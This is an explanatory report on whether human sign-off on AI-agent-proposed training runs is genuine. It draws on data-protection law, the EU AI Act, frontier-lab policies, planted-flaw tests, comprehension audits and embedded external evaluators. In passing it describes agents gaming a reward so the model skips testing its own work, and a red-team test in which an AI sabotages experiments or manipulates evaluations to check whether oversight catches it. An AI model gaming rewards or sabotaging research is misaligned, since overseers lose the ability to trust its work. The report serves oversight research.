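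A crumple zone can exist even when the person is partly at fault, because Elish's argument is about how blame is shared. In the 2018 Uber crash, the safety driver had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators criticised its safety culture.

A good reason to name an approver is that somebody has to be answerable, and without a named person responsibility could disappear among a company's teams and agents. But a name alone does not achieve tracing and, as the experiments with pilots suggest, may not make the approver more careful. It would be fairer to give blame and power to the same people. The research lead could then answer for what she was able to inspect and refuse, and the executives who set her deadline could answer for the deadline.

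Ben Green's criticism goes further, to the rules that put people in this position. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms they could not otherwise have defended. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's conclusion that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

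Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe. They point out that the law can encourage this. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. This would have given companies a reason to claim a human role without explaining what the person did.

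One reply to Green is that a weak check is better than none. An approver only as accurate as the programmers who judged AI-written assertions would still reduce the share of flawed runs from 5% to about 3.5%, which is an improvement if the company would have run the same proposals without her.

Green argues that adding an approver may not reduce the share of runs that are flawed. Suppose a company without an approver lets agents start runs only in areas where 3% of their proposals are flawed. Once it has an approver, it feels safe enough to let them work in areas where 10% are flawed. With the programmers' rates, about 7% of the runs she approves will be flawed, more than twice the share if the company had never appointed her. We don't know whether approval has this effect inside AI companies, but the worry is reasonable because adding an approver often goes together with giving agents more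 freedom.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the policy assumes. Under the same rule, the research lead's company could not cite her approval as a safeguard until it had evidence that she catches flaws.

### Human decisions in data protection law

European courts and regulators have already had to judge when a person's involvement in a decision is real, mostly in disputes about loans and jobs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, legally authorised decisions and explicit consent. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click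 "confirm" on every result.

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The person carrying it out must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying an automated result without any actual influence on the outcome doesn't count as oversight.

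These laws do not govern training decisions. Article 22 protects the person a decision is about, and a decision to start a training run is not about anyone in particular. The GDPR can restrict the use of personal data in training, but it does not determine who approves the run. The legal tests are still useful here because courts and regulators developed them for organisations that had a reason to exaggerate the human role in their decisions.

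Under the 2018 guidelines, the research lead would need the power to make a refusal last. She has no real authority over the run if a vice-president can restart it the next morning without answering her objection. She would also need to understand the reward well enough to change it, and to read at least some of the logs and practice tasks as well as the two-page summary.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely the person was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because SCHUFA could have denied deciding anything and the bank could not have explained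 the score.

The ruling matters for any process in which a person has the last word. A bank employee might have been a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since no refusal could go out without them, but the decision could still have been SCHUFA's in law. Baum and Laux treat the legal question as separate from whose action was necessary. By analogy, if the research lead draws strongly on the agents' recommendation, the agents made the decision when they wrote "proceed".

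This test would be hard to apply by counting how often she agrees with the agents. Suppose the agents recommend proceeding with all 200 proposals in the earlier example. The careful approver agrees with 86.5% of the recommendations and her less attentive colleague with 90%, a small difference even though the careful approver catches far more of the flawed proposals. An investigator would need to know what each of them looked at and what would have changed their minds.

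The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this kind of evidence in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud, and it said its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber's description of its procedure did not show the human involvement to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

To meet the same standard for a training run, a company would have to show what the research lead was qualified to judge, which files she opened, what she asked the agents, and what she did with the answers. A signed form or a written policy would not be enough. If the engineer who remembered the earlier bonuses had never spoken to her, that would count against the company. Such records can be faked or padded, but they are harder to produce for someone who approved a run after 20 seconds.

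The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also permits many more solely automated decisions than before, provided that people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. EU law, by contrast, prohibits such decisions by default.

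Under the British test, it would matter how much of the decision the agents had made before the research lead saw it. They had made most of it, since they chose the reward, the trials and the figures in the summary. But the degree of profiling is only one factor, and she could still show that she had reopened some of those choices. She might, for example, have asked for the trial in which the bonus depended on testing and compared its results with those in the summary.

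### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

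Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act differs in kind from Article 22 of the GDPR. Lawyers usually read Article 22 as requiring a person to take part in the decision, whereas Article 14 requires someone outside it who is prepared and able to correct the system. The research lead could satisfy this reading of Article 22 by signing, yet still fail Article 14 if she had no way to stop the run after it began. Wilson and colleagues think the legal meaning of Article 14 is still unclear.

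Making people aware of automation bias is also a modest safeguard. In the flight experiments, such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Article 14 also requires that people be able to interpret the output, which is closer to what the research lead needs.

Article 14 would not apply to her work in any case. It covers high-risk systems, which are mainly those with listed uses, such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and those in products that already need safety checks. An agent that writes reward code fits neither category, and the Act largely exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market. The obligations are also not yet in force. The EU first set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk uses, but amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

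### Rules on who may start a training run

The rules for the most advanced models come closer to covering training decisions. They mainly require companies to have and describe a risk process, and they let the companies decide who approves what.

| Rule or policy | Decision on a training run | What the approver must understand |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The company continues development only if it judges the risks acceptable | No set standard |
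| California's frontier AI law | The company follows its own published framework | No set standard |
| New York's frontier AI law, from January 2027 | The company follows its own published framework | No set standard |
| OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines | Several senior leaders can each veto the run | No reported standard |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 version | No named approver for each run | No set standard |

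The EU code goes furthest of the public rules. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, and its safety chapter covers development as well as release. Signatories promise to make suitable people, including members of the executive team, responsible for managing the models' risks. But the code does not require any of those people to approve each run or show that they understand it.

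California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must review those assessments when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger, which could make refusing less risky for them, although it gives them no veto. New York amended its own law to follow California's closely. Illinois adopted a law in 2026 that also relies on published safety frameworks, and it does not appear to require a named person to approve training runs either. Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress pass laws on how companies manage the risks of automated AI R&D and on whistleblower protection.

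OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the California law and the EU code. For the most serious risks, it relies on an older policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version of that policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The advisory group is thus in much the same position as the Challenger engineers, except that a board committee can see what the leaders did. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

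OpenAI's September guidelines give safety staff more power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that the reviewers of a safety case include the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each of them can veto the run. Before the review, a colleague from another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case and for the response to any incident, which according to IT之家 counts in the leader's performance review. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.

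This comes closest to giving blame and power to the same people. A head of safety with a veto can refuse without persuading the head of research, but must then withstand the pressure that follows. The leader who answers for the run's safety probably also answers for finishing it, and can be rewarded for both in a performance review. OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects to change them. Neither account mentions any test of whether the leaders understand the safety case, so three executives could all let a run go ahead without understanding it.

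Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which directly concerns automated AI R&D. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

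Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop training. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to halt training if the required safeguards were not ready. The February 2026 version dropped that promise and relies mainly on published risk reports, in which Anthropic must explain the dangers and argue that its safeguards are adequate. The policy gives senior people, including a Responsible Scaling Officer, a part in these judgements. But it does not specify what a research lead at the company must understand before she signs, or guarantee that the run will stop if she doesn't sign.

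## Measuring whether approval is genuine

A company that requires approvals can use its records to count how many proposals its research lead accepted and refused, and to see how long she took over each one. As the earlier example of the two approvers showed, the company can't tell from these figures whether she stops flawed runs.

### Counts that mislead

Suppose that at each of two companies, agents submit 200 proposals in a year and the approver refuses 10.

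| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals submitted | 10 | 20 |
| Proposals refused | 10 | 10 |
| Flawed proposals among those refused | 8 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 5% |
| Flawed proposals among the 190 approved | 2 | 19 |

The first company has good agents and an approver who catches most of their mistakes. The second has worse agents and an approver whose refusals are no better than random. Managers at both companies see a refusal rate of 5%. If *b* is the share of proposals that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false refusal rate, as before, then the refusal rate is *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*. Managers know only the total, not *b*, *d* or *f*. Setting a target for refusals would not help, because an approver can meet it by refusing sound proposals.

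Companies also publish how often people intervene in agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues consider this the closest published proxy for understanding, but a poor one. Reading the agent's code and correcting a wrong assumption counts as an intervention, but so does seeing a crash and telling the agent to try again. Interventions may also become rarer because the agents have improved or because people have stopped checking their work.

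Time spent on review has a similar weakness. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking review time with software, but note that hours on screen don't capture mental effort. They also suggest adding a short survey to existing sign-offs for training runs. The research lead would record whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that she adopted largely unchanged. Her answers would help an investigator see how much of the decision the agents had prepared, though Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

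### Planting flaws on purpose

A company can estimate the research lead's detection rate by submitting some proposals with flaws it already knows about. An engineer outside the lead's team might take a sound proposal, add practice tasks that copy the evaluation questions, and put it in the lead's ordinary queue. The engineer keeps a sealed record of the change and, if the lead approves the proposal, withdraws it before anything runs. The share of these proposals that the lead refuses or sends back estimates her detection rate.

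Her reasons for refusing matter too. If she refuses 10% of sound proposals, she will probably refuse some proposals with planted flaws for reasons unrelated to the flaw, and the company should not count those as detections. It also needs a separate estimate of how often she refuses sound proposals, since someone who refuses everything would appear to catch every planted flaw. A second team could examine a sample of her ordinary refusals to see how many were justified.

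In Anthropic's test of this kind, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Airports run such tests routinely. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report that many airports use threat image projection to measure how well their security officers detect threats. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a bomb or another threat to the picture of a passenger's bag, and the officer has to spot it.

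Projection may also improve detection. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists greater vigilance, motivation and familiarity with threats among the benefits of projection. QinetiQ has supported the UK's regulated use of the system for over 20 years, so it has an interest in the system being seen as effective. Projected threats should also weaken the low-prevalence effect, because they make targets less rare. Real bombs are too rare to show directly whether officers who do well on projected threats also catch more real ones.

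The same reasoning applies to the approver whose detection rate fell from 80% to 53% when only 2 proposals in 200 were flawed. Planting about eight more flawed proposals would bring the flawed share back to roughly 5%. If she cannot tell planted flaws from real ones, and has to answer for those she misses, she has a reason to return to her stricter threshold. She would then also refuse about 19 sound proposals a year instead of four.

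### How far to trust the result

Planting only a few flaws gives a rough estimate of the research lead's detection rate. If she catches 8 of 10, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). If she catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in her rate from 80% to 60%, the company would need to plant about 80 flaws before the change and another 80 after it. At one flaw a week, each set would take about a year and a half.

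*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, from 2005, strongly recommends combining data until the sample is large enough before scoring an individual airport screening officer. It also calls for a large library of threats that represent the items officers are supposed to find. Difficulty depends on the object, its angle, what covers it and how cluttered the bag is, so two officers' scores may differ because one had harder images. Scores for approvers who receive different planted flaws are hard to compare for the same reason.

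The planted flaws also have to look like the rest of the work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some projected threats look artificial, which could undermine the technique. An officer might learn to spot the artificial edge of the image rather than the threat. If a hurried engineer writes the planted flaws and agents write everything else, the research lead could pass the test by noticing a change in style.

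Approvers who know tests exist will probably read more carefully. This is a benefit as long as they can't tell which proposals are tests. If tests always arrive in the last week of a quarter, the company will measure only how carefully approvers read in those weeks.

Making the flaws realistic in substance is harder. A company can only plant kinds of flaws it has thought of, and the most dangerous ones may be those nobody has recognised yet. An approver who catches 95% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones will score well on a test made up of obvious flaws, even if the agents' current flaws are subtle. Flaws that the company discovered late in its own past runs would make better test material, because reviewers have already missed them once.

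Chan and colleagues propose a related test, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses or manipulate evaluation results in a copy of the company's research environment. The company records the percentage of these actions that its oversight catches. The test doesn't measure how often models would attempt them unprompted. Bodkin and colleagues object that, as described, it mainly tests automated monitoring. But a company could also send the sabotaged work to a human approver, to test whether they catch flaws written in the agents' own style.

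All these tests use up reviewers' time. Planting flaws in code changes takes little time, but if the research lead needs three days to study a major proposal, eight fake ones a year would take her 24 working days. If she sees only six real proposals a year, she would be reviewing more fake ones than real ones. When large decisions are rare, the company needs a way to learn more from each decision.

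### An oral examination for the people responsible

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 measure whether approval is genuine by questioning people about work they have already accepted. The auditors choose a "contribution", a meaningful unit of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

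The paper turns the idea of a minimum level of understanding into three depths:

| Depth | What it covers | A question about the successor's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team did the work | Does a model still earn the bonus if it gives up on a task? |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | Which trial went differently from the others, and what did you do about it? |
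| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | No answer required beyond what the industry generally knows |

Outside auditors would first spend time learning the company's systems, as a new employee does. They would then follow code changes, experiments and approvals, choosing some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a fall in review comments. They would prepare without telling the team, then hold the meeting so soon after announcing the audit that the team would not have time to learn what it had not understood.

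The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must say when an answer rests on something they learned after accepting the work. The auditors can use AI to prepare, but they must understand the contribution well enough to ask follow-up questions and justify the grade themselves.

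A team passes if at least one member can answer adequately on every important aspect. A team with minor gaps passes conditionally and must close them by a deadline. A team with even one critical gap fails. It then stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use. After repeated failures, the unit can lose its authority to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

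The team or its managers can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight group. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new examination would give the team time to study. The restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues include two invented cases, which a Claude model drafted and they edited. In the first, agents have written about 70% of a program that tries many training settings and automatically promotes the best model. People have reviewed every change, and the code has passed its automatic tests. The team lead explains the design well and says that the program excludes runs that end early. When an auditor asks to see where, the team finds that the code instead fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median score from completed runs, so an unfinished run could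 win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

In the second case, an engineer gets a strange evaluation result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer can't justify discarding the first run and never entered the problem in the bug tracker. The team still passes, with recommendations, because the engineer knows what happened and can reason about it. Bodkin and colleagues want the grade to measure understanding alone, partly so that people have less reason to hide mistakes.

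A pass therefore doesn't mean that the approval was right. The research lead could understand the reward perfectly and still accept a flaw in it, and a test with a planted flaw might have revealed this. Because the rule requires only one knowledgeable member, the team can also pass if the engineer who remembers the earlier bonuses attends the meeting, even though the lead signed without knowing about them. The lead's approval would then fail the tracing condition, so for large training runs the auditors should also question the person who signed.

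### What seventeen audits can establish

The calculation behind the number of audits is short. Let *f* now stand for the share of contributions that would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − *f*. If failures are independent of one another, *n* contributions all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

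With *f* = 25% and *n* = 17, the chance that every audit passes is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.75%. The auditors therefore have a 99.2% chance of finding at least one failure, which agrees with the 99% that Bodkin and colleagues give for a quarterly budget of 17 audits. If only 5% of contributions would fail, the auditors would have a 58% chance of finding a failure with 17 audits and would need 90 audits to reach 99%.

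The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60% of them, the chance of finding at least one would drop from 99% to 94% when a quarter of contributions would fail, and from 58% to 40% when a twentieth would. Mediocre auditors could still discover that a company had widely lost control of its own research, but they would often miss the early stages.

A small number of audits can reveal a failure but can't measure the failure rate precisely. One failure in 17 audits is about 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 29%. If all 17 pass, a true rate as high as 16% is still plausible. Audits chosen because of warning signs will find more failures than a random sample would, so using them to estimate the overall rate overestimates it. This is why Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some contributions at random and report those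 results separately.

### Objections and an untested pilot

One objection is that the examination is too demanding, because nobody fully understands modern AI models. The reply is that the third depth is limited.

People might also cram for an audit after approving a proposal. If the research lead studies every proposal before signing because she might have to explain it later, the audits are working. The short notice and follow-up questions make cramming after approval harder, and auditors look for records showing what the team knew when it approved the proposal. Bodkin and colleagues also rule out disciplinary action after a failed audit, to reduce the temptation to cheat. Some temptation remains, because a failed audit can stop a whole team's release and colleagues will know who couldn't answer.

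The auditors' independence is a more serious difficulty. Managers can pressure internal auditors when a release is due, and outside firms may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues propose mandatory external audits by auditors whom the company does not choose and who must remain certified. They concede that the few organisations now qualified rely on companies' voluntary participation, and so may be unwilling to report failures. They favour binding rules for all developers partly because competition could lead companies to weaken the audits over time.

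In the proposed pilot, two external auditors would spend about two weeks learning the company's systems and then conduct two audits a week, for at least 22 audits over about three months. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one. The auditors would need about 1,000 hours in total and the company's staff about 150, not counting the time to introduce the auditors and set up their access. A failure would have no binding consequences during the pilot. One criterion for success is that two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time.

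Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found almost no gaps, this could mean either that staff understand their work or that the examination fails to detect ignorance. One remedy would be to have a few volunteers answer questions about another team's work without telling the auditors. If the volunteers also passed, that would show the examination doesn't detect ignorance.

Bodkin and colleagues reported no real-world experience with comprehension audits when they published the proposal. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's commitment to embedded evaluators included testing what staff understand.

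### Counting the flaws that got through

Companies can also look back at mistakes they have already found. Chan and colleagues call this an oversight effectiveness retrospective. For a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how someone monitored a training run, the company records:

- whether a person reviewed it, in what way, and how much AI helped
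- which defects it contained and how serious they were
- whether anyone found them during review, before the work went into use, or afterwards

The company then reports, for each severity level, the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects went unnoticed. If serious defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the work needs more oversight than it is getting. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it estimated how many of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai failures its automated reviewer would have flagged.

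Unlike planted flaws, these are real, but the record includes only those that someone eventually found. Suppose 100 changes contain flaws. Reviewers catch 40, users run into another 20 later, and nobody notices the remaining 40. The company will calculate a detection rate of 40 out of 60, or 67%, when the true rate is 40%. The error is probably larger for training decisions than for ordinary code, since flaws in a trained model can stay hidden more easily.

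Chan and colleagues rate the method's feasibility as low to moderate and expect it to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight. People disagree about what counts as a defect in a research analysis, and "review" can mean a glance at one company and a detailed audit at another. Bodkin and colleagues add that the results arrive late and come with no threshold at which a company should limit automation. A retrospective is therefore more useful for finding realistic flaws to plant in other tests than for deciding whether to trust current approvals.

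### What embedded evaluators could check

Outsiders used to run their tests mostly on finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They would also reveal little about how a company had approved a training run.

A review of documents can already expose weak evidence. METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. METR agreed with the conclusion, citing other evidence, but found that the report did not adequately support it. The staff survey behind the argument had too small a sample, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

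In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

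With access like this, evaluators could probably reconstruct an individual approval. They could compare the agents' summary with the logs, ask the approver what she had read, and find out whether a refusal had stopped the run. This is similar to the evidence the Amsterdam court found missing from Uber's account of its human reviews.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts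 from training and testing, and safety case documents. Transluce could use this access to check whether a safety case matches the results behind it, but would have more trouble finding out whether the executives who approved the run had read the safety case.

Talking to employees would help assessors judge whether approval is genuine, but OpenAI restricts these conversations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat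 Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too socially close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's criticism of the February report is some evidence that it will contradict Anthropic in public. But that review did not overturn the company's conclusion, so it tested METR's independence much less than a finding that should halt a training run would.

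Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot and can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full findings. Its published terms don't give it the power to stop a run, and they bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce discovered that OpenAI had approved a successor model based on a misleading summary, it could tell the committee but might have to keep the details from the public while the model remained internal.

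## Procedures that make approval more than a formality

An outside evaluator who reconstructs an approval may find that the research lead missed a flaw, but by then the run may be over. To prevent the mistake, the company has to change what the lead does before she signs. Several procedures could help, each addressing a particular way approval fails, but all of them take time that reviewers already lack.

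### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The simplest way to keep the agents' recommendation from anchoring the approver is to have her write down a provisional verdict, with reasons, before the software shows her the recommendation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are obstacles that push people to think before they accept an answer. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to get it.

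When the advice was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 27% of the time if they faced an obstacle. People without AI picked correctly 49% of the time, so the obstacles recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. The three obstacles did not differ significantly. Across all questions, people with and without an obstacle were about equally accurate, which suggests that the obstacles also led people to reject some good advice. An approver should usually accept that trade, because approving a flawed run does more harm than refusing a sound one.

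Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US physicians consulted a customised GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Seeing the AI's opinion first was significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the model working alone scored at least as well as the physicians, so following it usually helped. The trial therefore mainly measured how well people use good advice, and is weaker evidence on how to protect an approver from bad advice.

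Recording a first verdict also shows how the recommendation changes people's minds. For the physicians who judged before seeing the AI's opinion, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. A company could keep the same record for its approvers. If the research lead always moves towards the agents' view, even on proposals that later turn out to be flawed, her first verdicts are more useful than her final ones.

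### Reading a random sample of the raw evidence

A flawed run and a sound one can have identical summaries, so the approver needs to see some evidence that the agents have not summarised. The research lead cannot read 4,000 transcripts, but a few are enough to reveal a common flaw. In the earlier example, the model tested its own work in 90% of attempts in the sound trial and 15% in the gamed one. If she reads ten transcripts at random and refuses approval when at least five show no testing, she will mistake one trial for the other less than once in 500. Reading ten transcripts takes 50 minutes at five minutes each.

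Rare flaws take much longer to find. If 1% of the 4,000 attempts contain a flaw, she has to read about 290 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one, which takes 24 hours.

The research lead, or a script she controls, has to draw the sample, because agents that choose the transcripts could leave out any that show problems. For the same reason, the training infrastructure, not the agents, should write the logs. The lead should also decide what would count as a warning sign before she starts reading, because a strange result is easier to explain away if nobody has defined a normal one in advance.

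### Writing the case against

A proposal gives reasons to proceed, and an approver who reads only those may never think of an objection. Having to write down her own reasons may help. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion, for example, relied on a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references.

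Students who had to justify each decision in writing adopted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only had to choose. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% against 81%). If the students had been approvers, the requirement would have raised their detection rate from 35% to 59% and lowered their false refusal rate from 19% to 14%. If 5% of proposals were flawed, the flawed share of approved proposals would fall from 4.1% to 2.4%. The requirement helped even though many of the justifications were superficial.

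The students had to explain acceptances as well as rejections. An approval form that requires reasons only for refusals would do the opposite of what the company wants, because it adds to the burden on the person refusing.

A company can go further and ask someone to argue against the proposal whatever their own opinion, as OpenAI's September guidelines do with their dissenting report. A set of standard questions takes less effort but may not achieve much. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People who first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered what-if questions about changing a step, but they did not do significantly better than people who answered no questions.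 In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants, the questions about assumptions were linked to lower accuracy.

Participants nevertheless rated the what-if questions as more helpful. Similarly, the people in the meal experiment who most trusted and liked the system did worse when its advice was wrong. Approvers' opinions of a procedure are therefore a poor guide to whether it works.

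### A second approver

If the research lead misreads the evidence, she is unlikely to notice her mistake alone. A second approver may catch it if they reach a verdict without knowing hers. The pairs in the flight simulator made as many errors as individuals, but they worked side by side, and each could leave the checking to the other.

Asking the second approver to ignore the first verdict is probably not enough. Everett and colleagues gave GPT-4 each case together with the physician's answers, and instructed it to analyse the case before considering those answers. The transcripts suggested that it did not, and that its "independent" opinion followed the physician's. People may find it just as hard to ignore an answer in front of them, so the software should hide the first verdict until the second approver has recorded their own.

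Suppose a run needs both approvals, both approvers have the careful approver's rates of 80% and 10%, and their errors are independent. Together they detect 96% of flaws, but they also refuse 19% of sound proposals, or 36 of the 190 in the earlier example. If they discuss the proposals on which they disagree instead of refusing them automatically, they will discuss about 37 of the 200. Two people from the same team will probably share some blind spots, so the real gain would be smaller, but review would still take twice as many hours.

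Discussion can also lead people to abandon a correct verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had judges choose between pairs of statements about little-known technologies after reading AI-written arguments for both. A weighted vote was the best of the methods tested for combining several people's judgements, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, judges in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In more varied panels, they gave way more often when they were wrong. The two approvers should therefore have different backgrounds and keep a record of their separate verdicts.

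### Time, training and rotation

A minimum review time prevents 20-second approvals. In the meal experiment, the 30-second wait worked about as well as deciding first, perhaps because people used it to form their own view. But an approver can spend the required time on something else, such as answering email.

A minimum review time also has to fit the workload. In workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. A minimum of two minutes per answer would have required 2 hours and 44 minutes. If a company sets a minimum without limiting the number of decisions, either decisions will pile up or approvers will keep files open for the required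 time without reviewing them.

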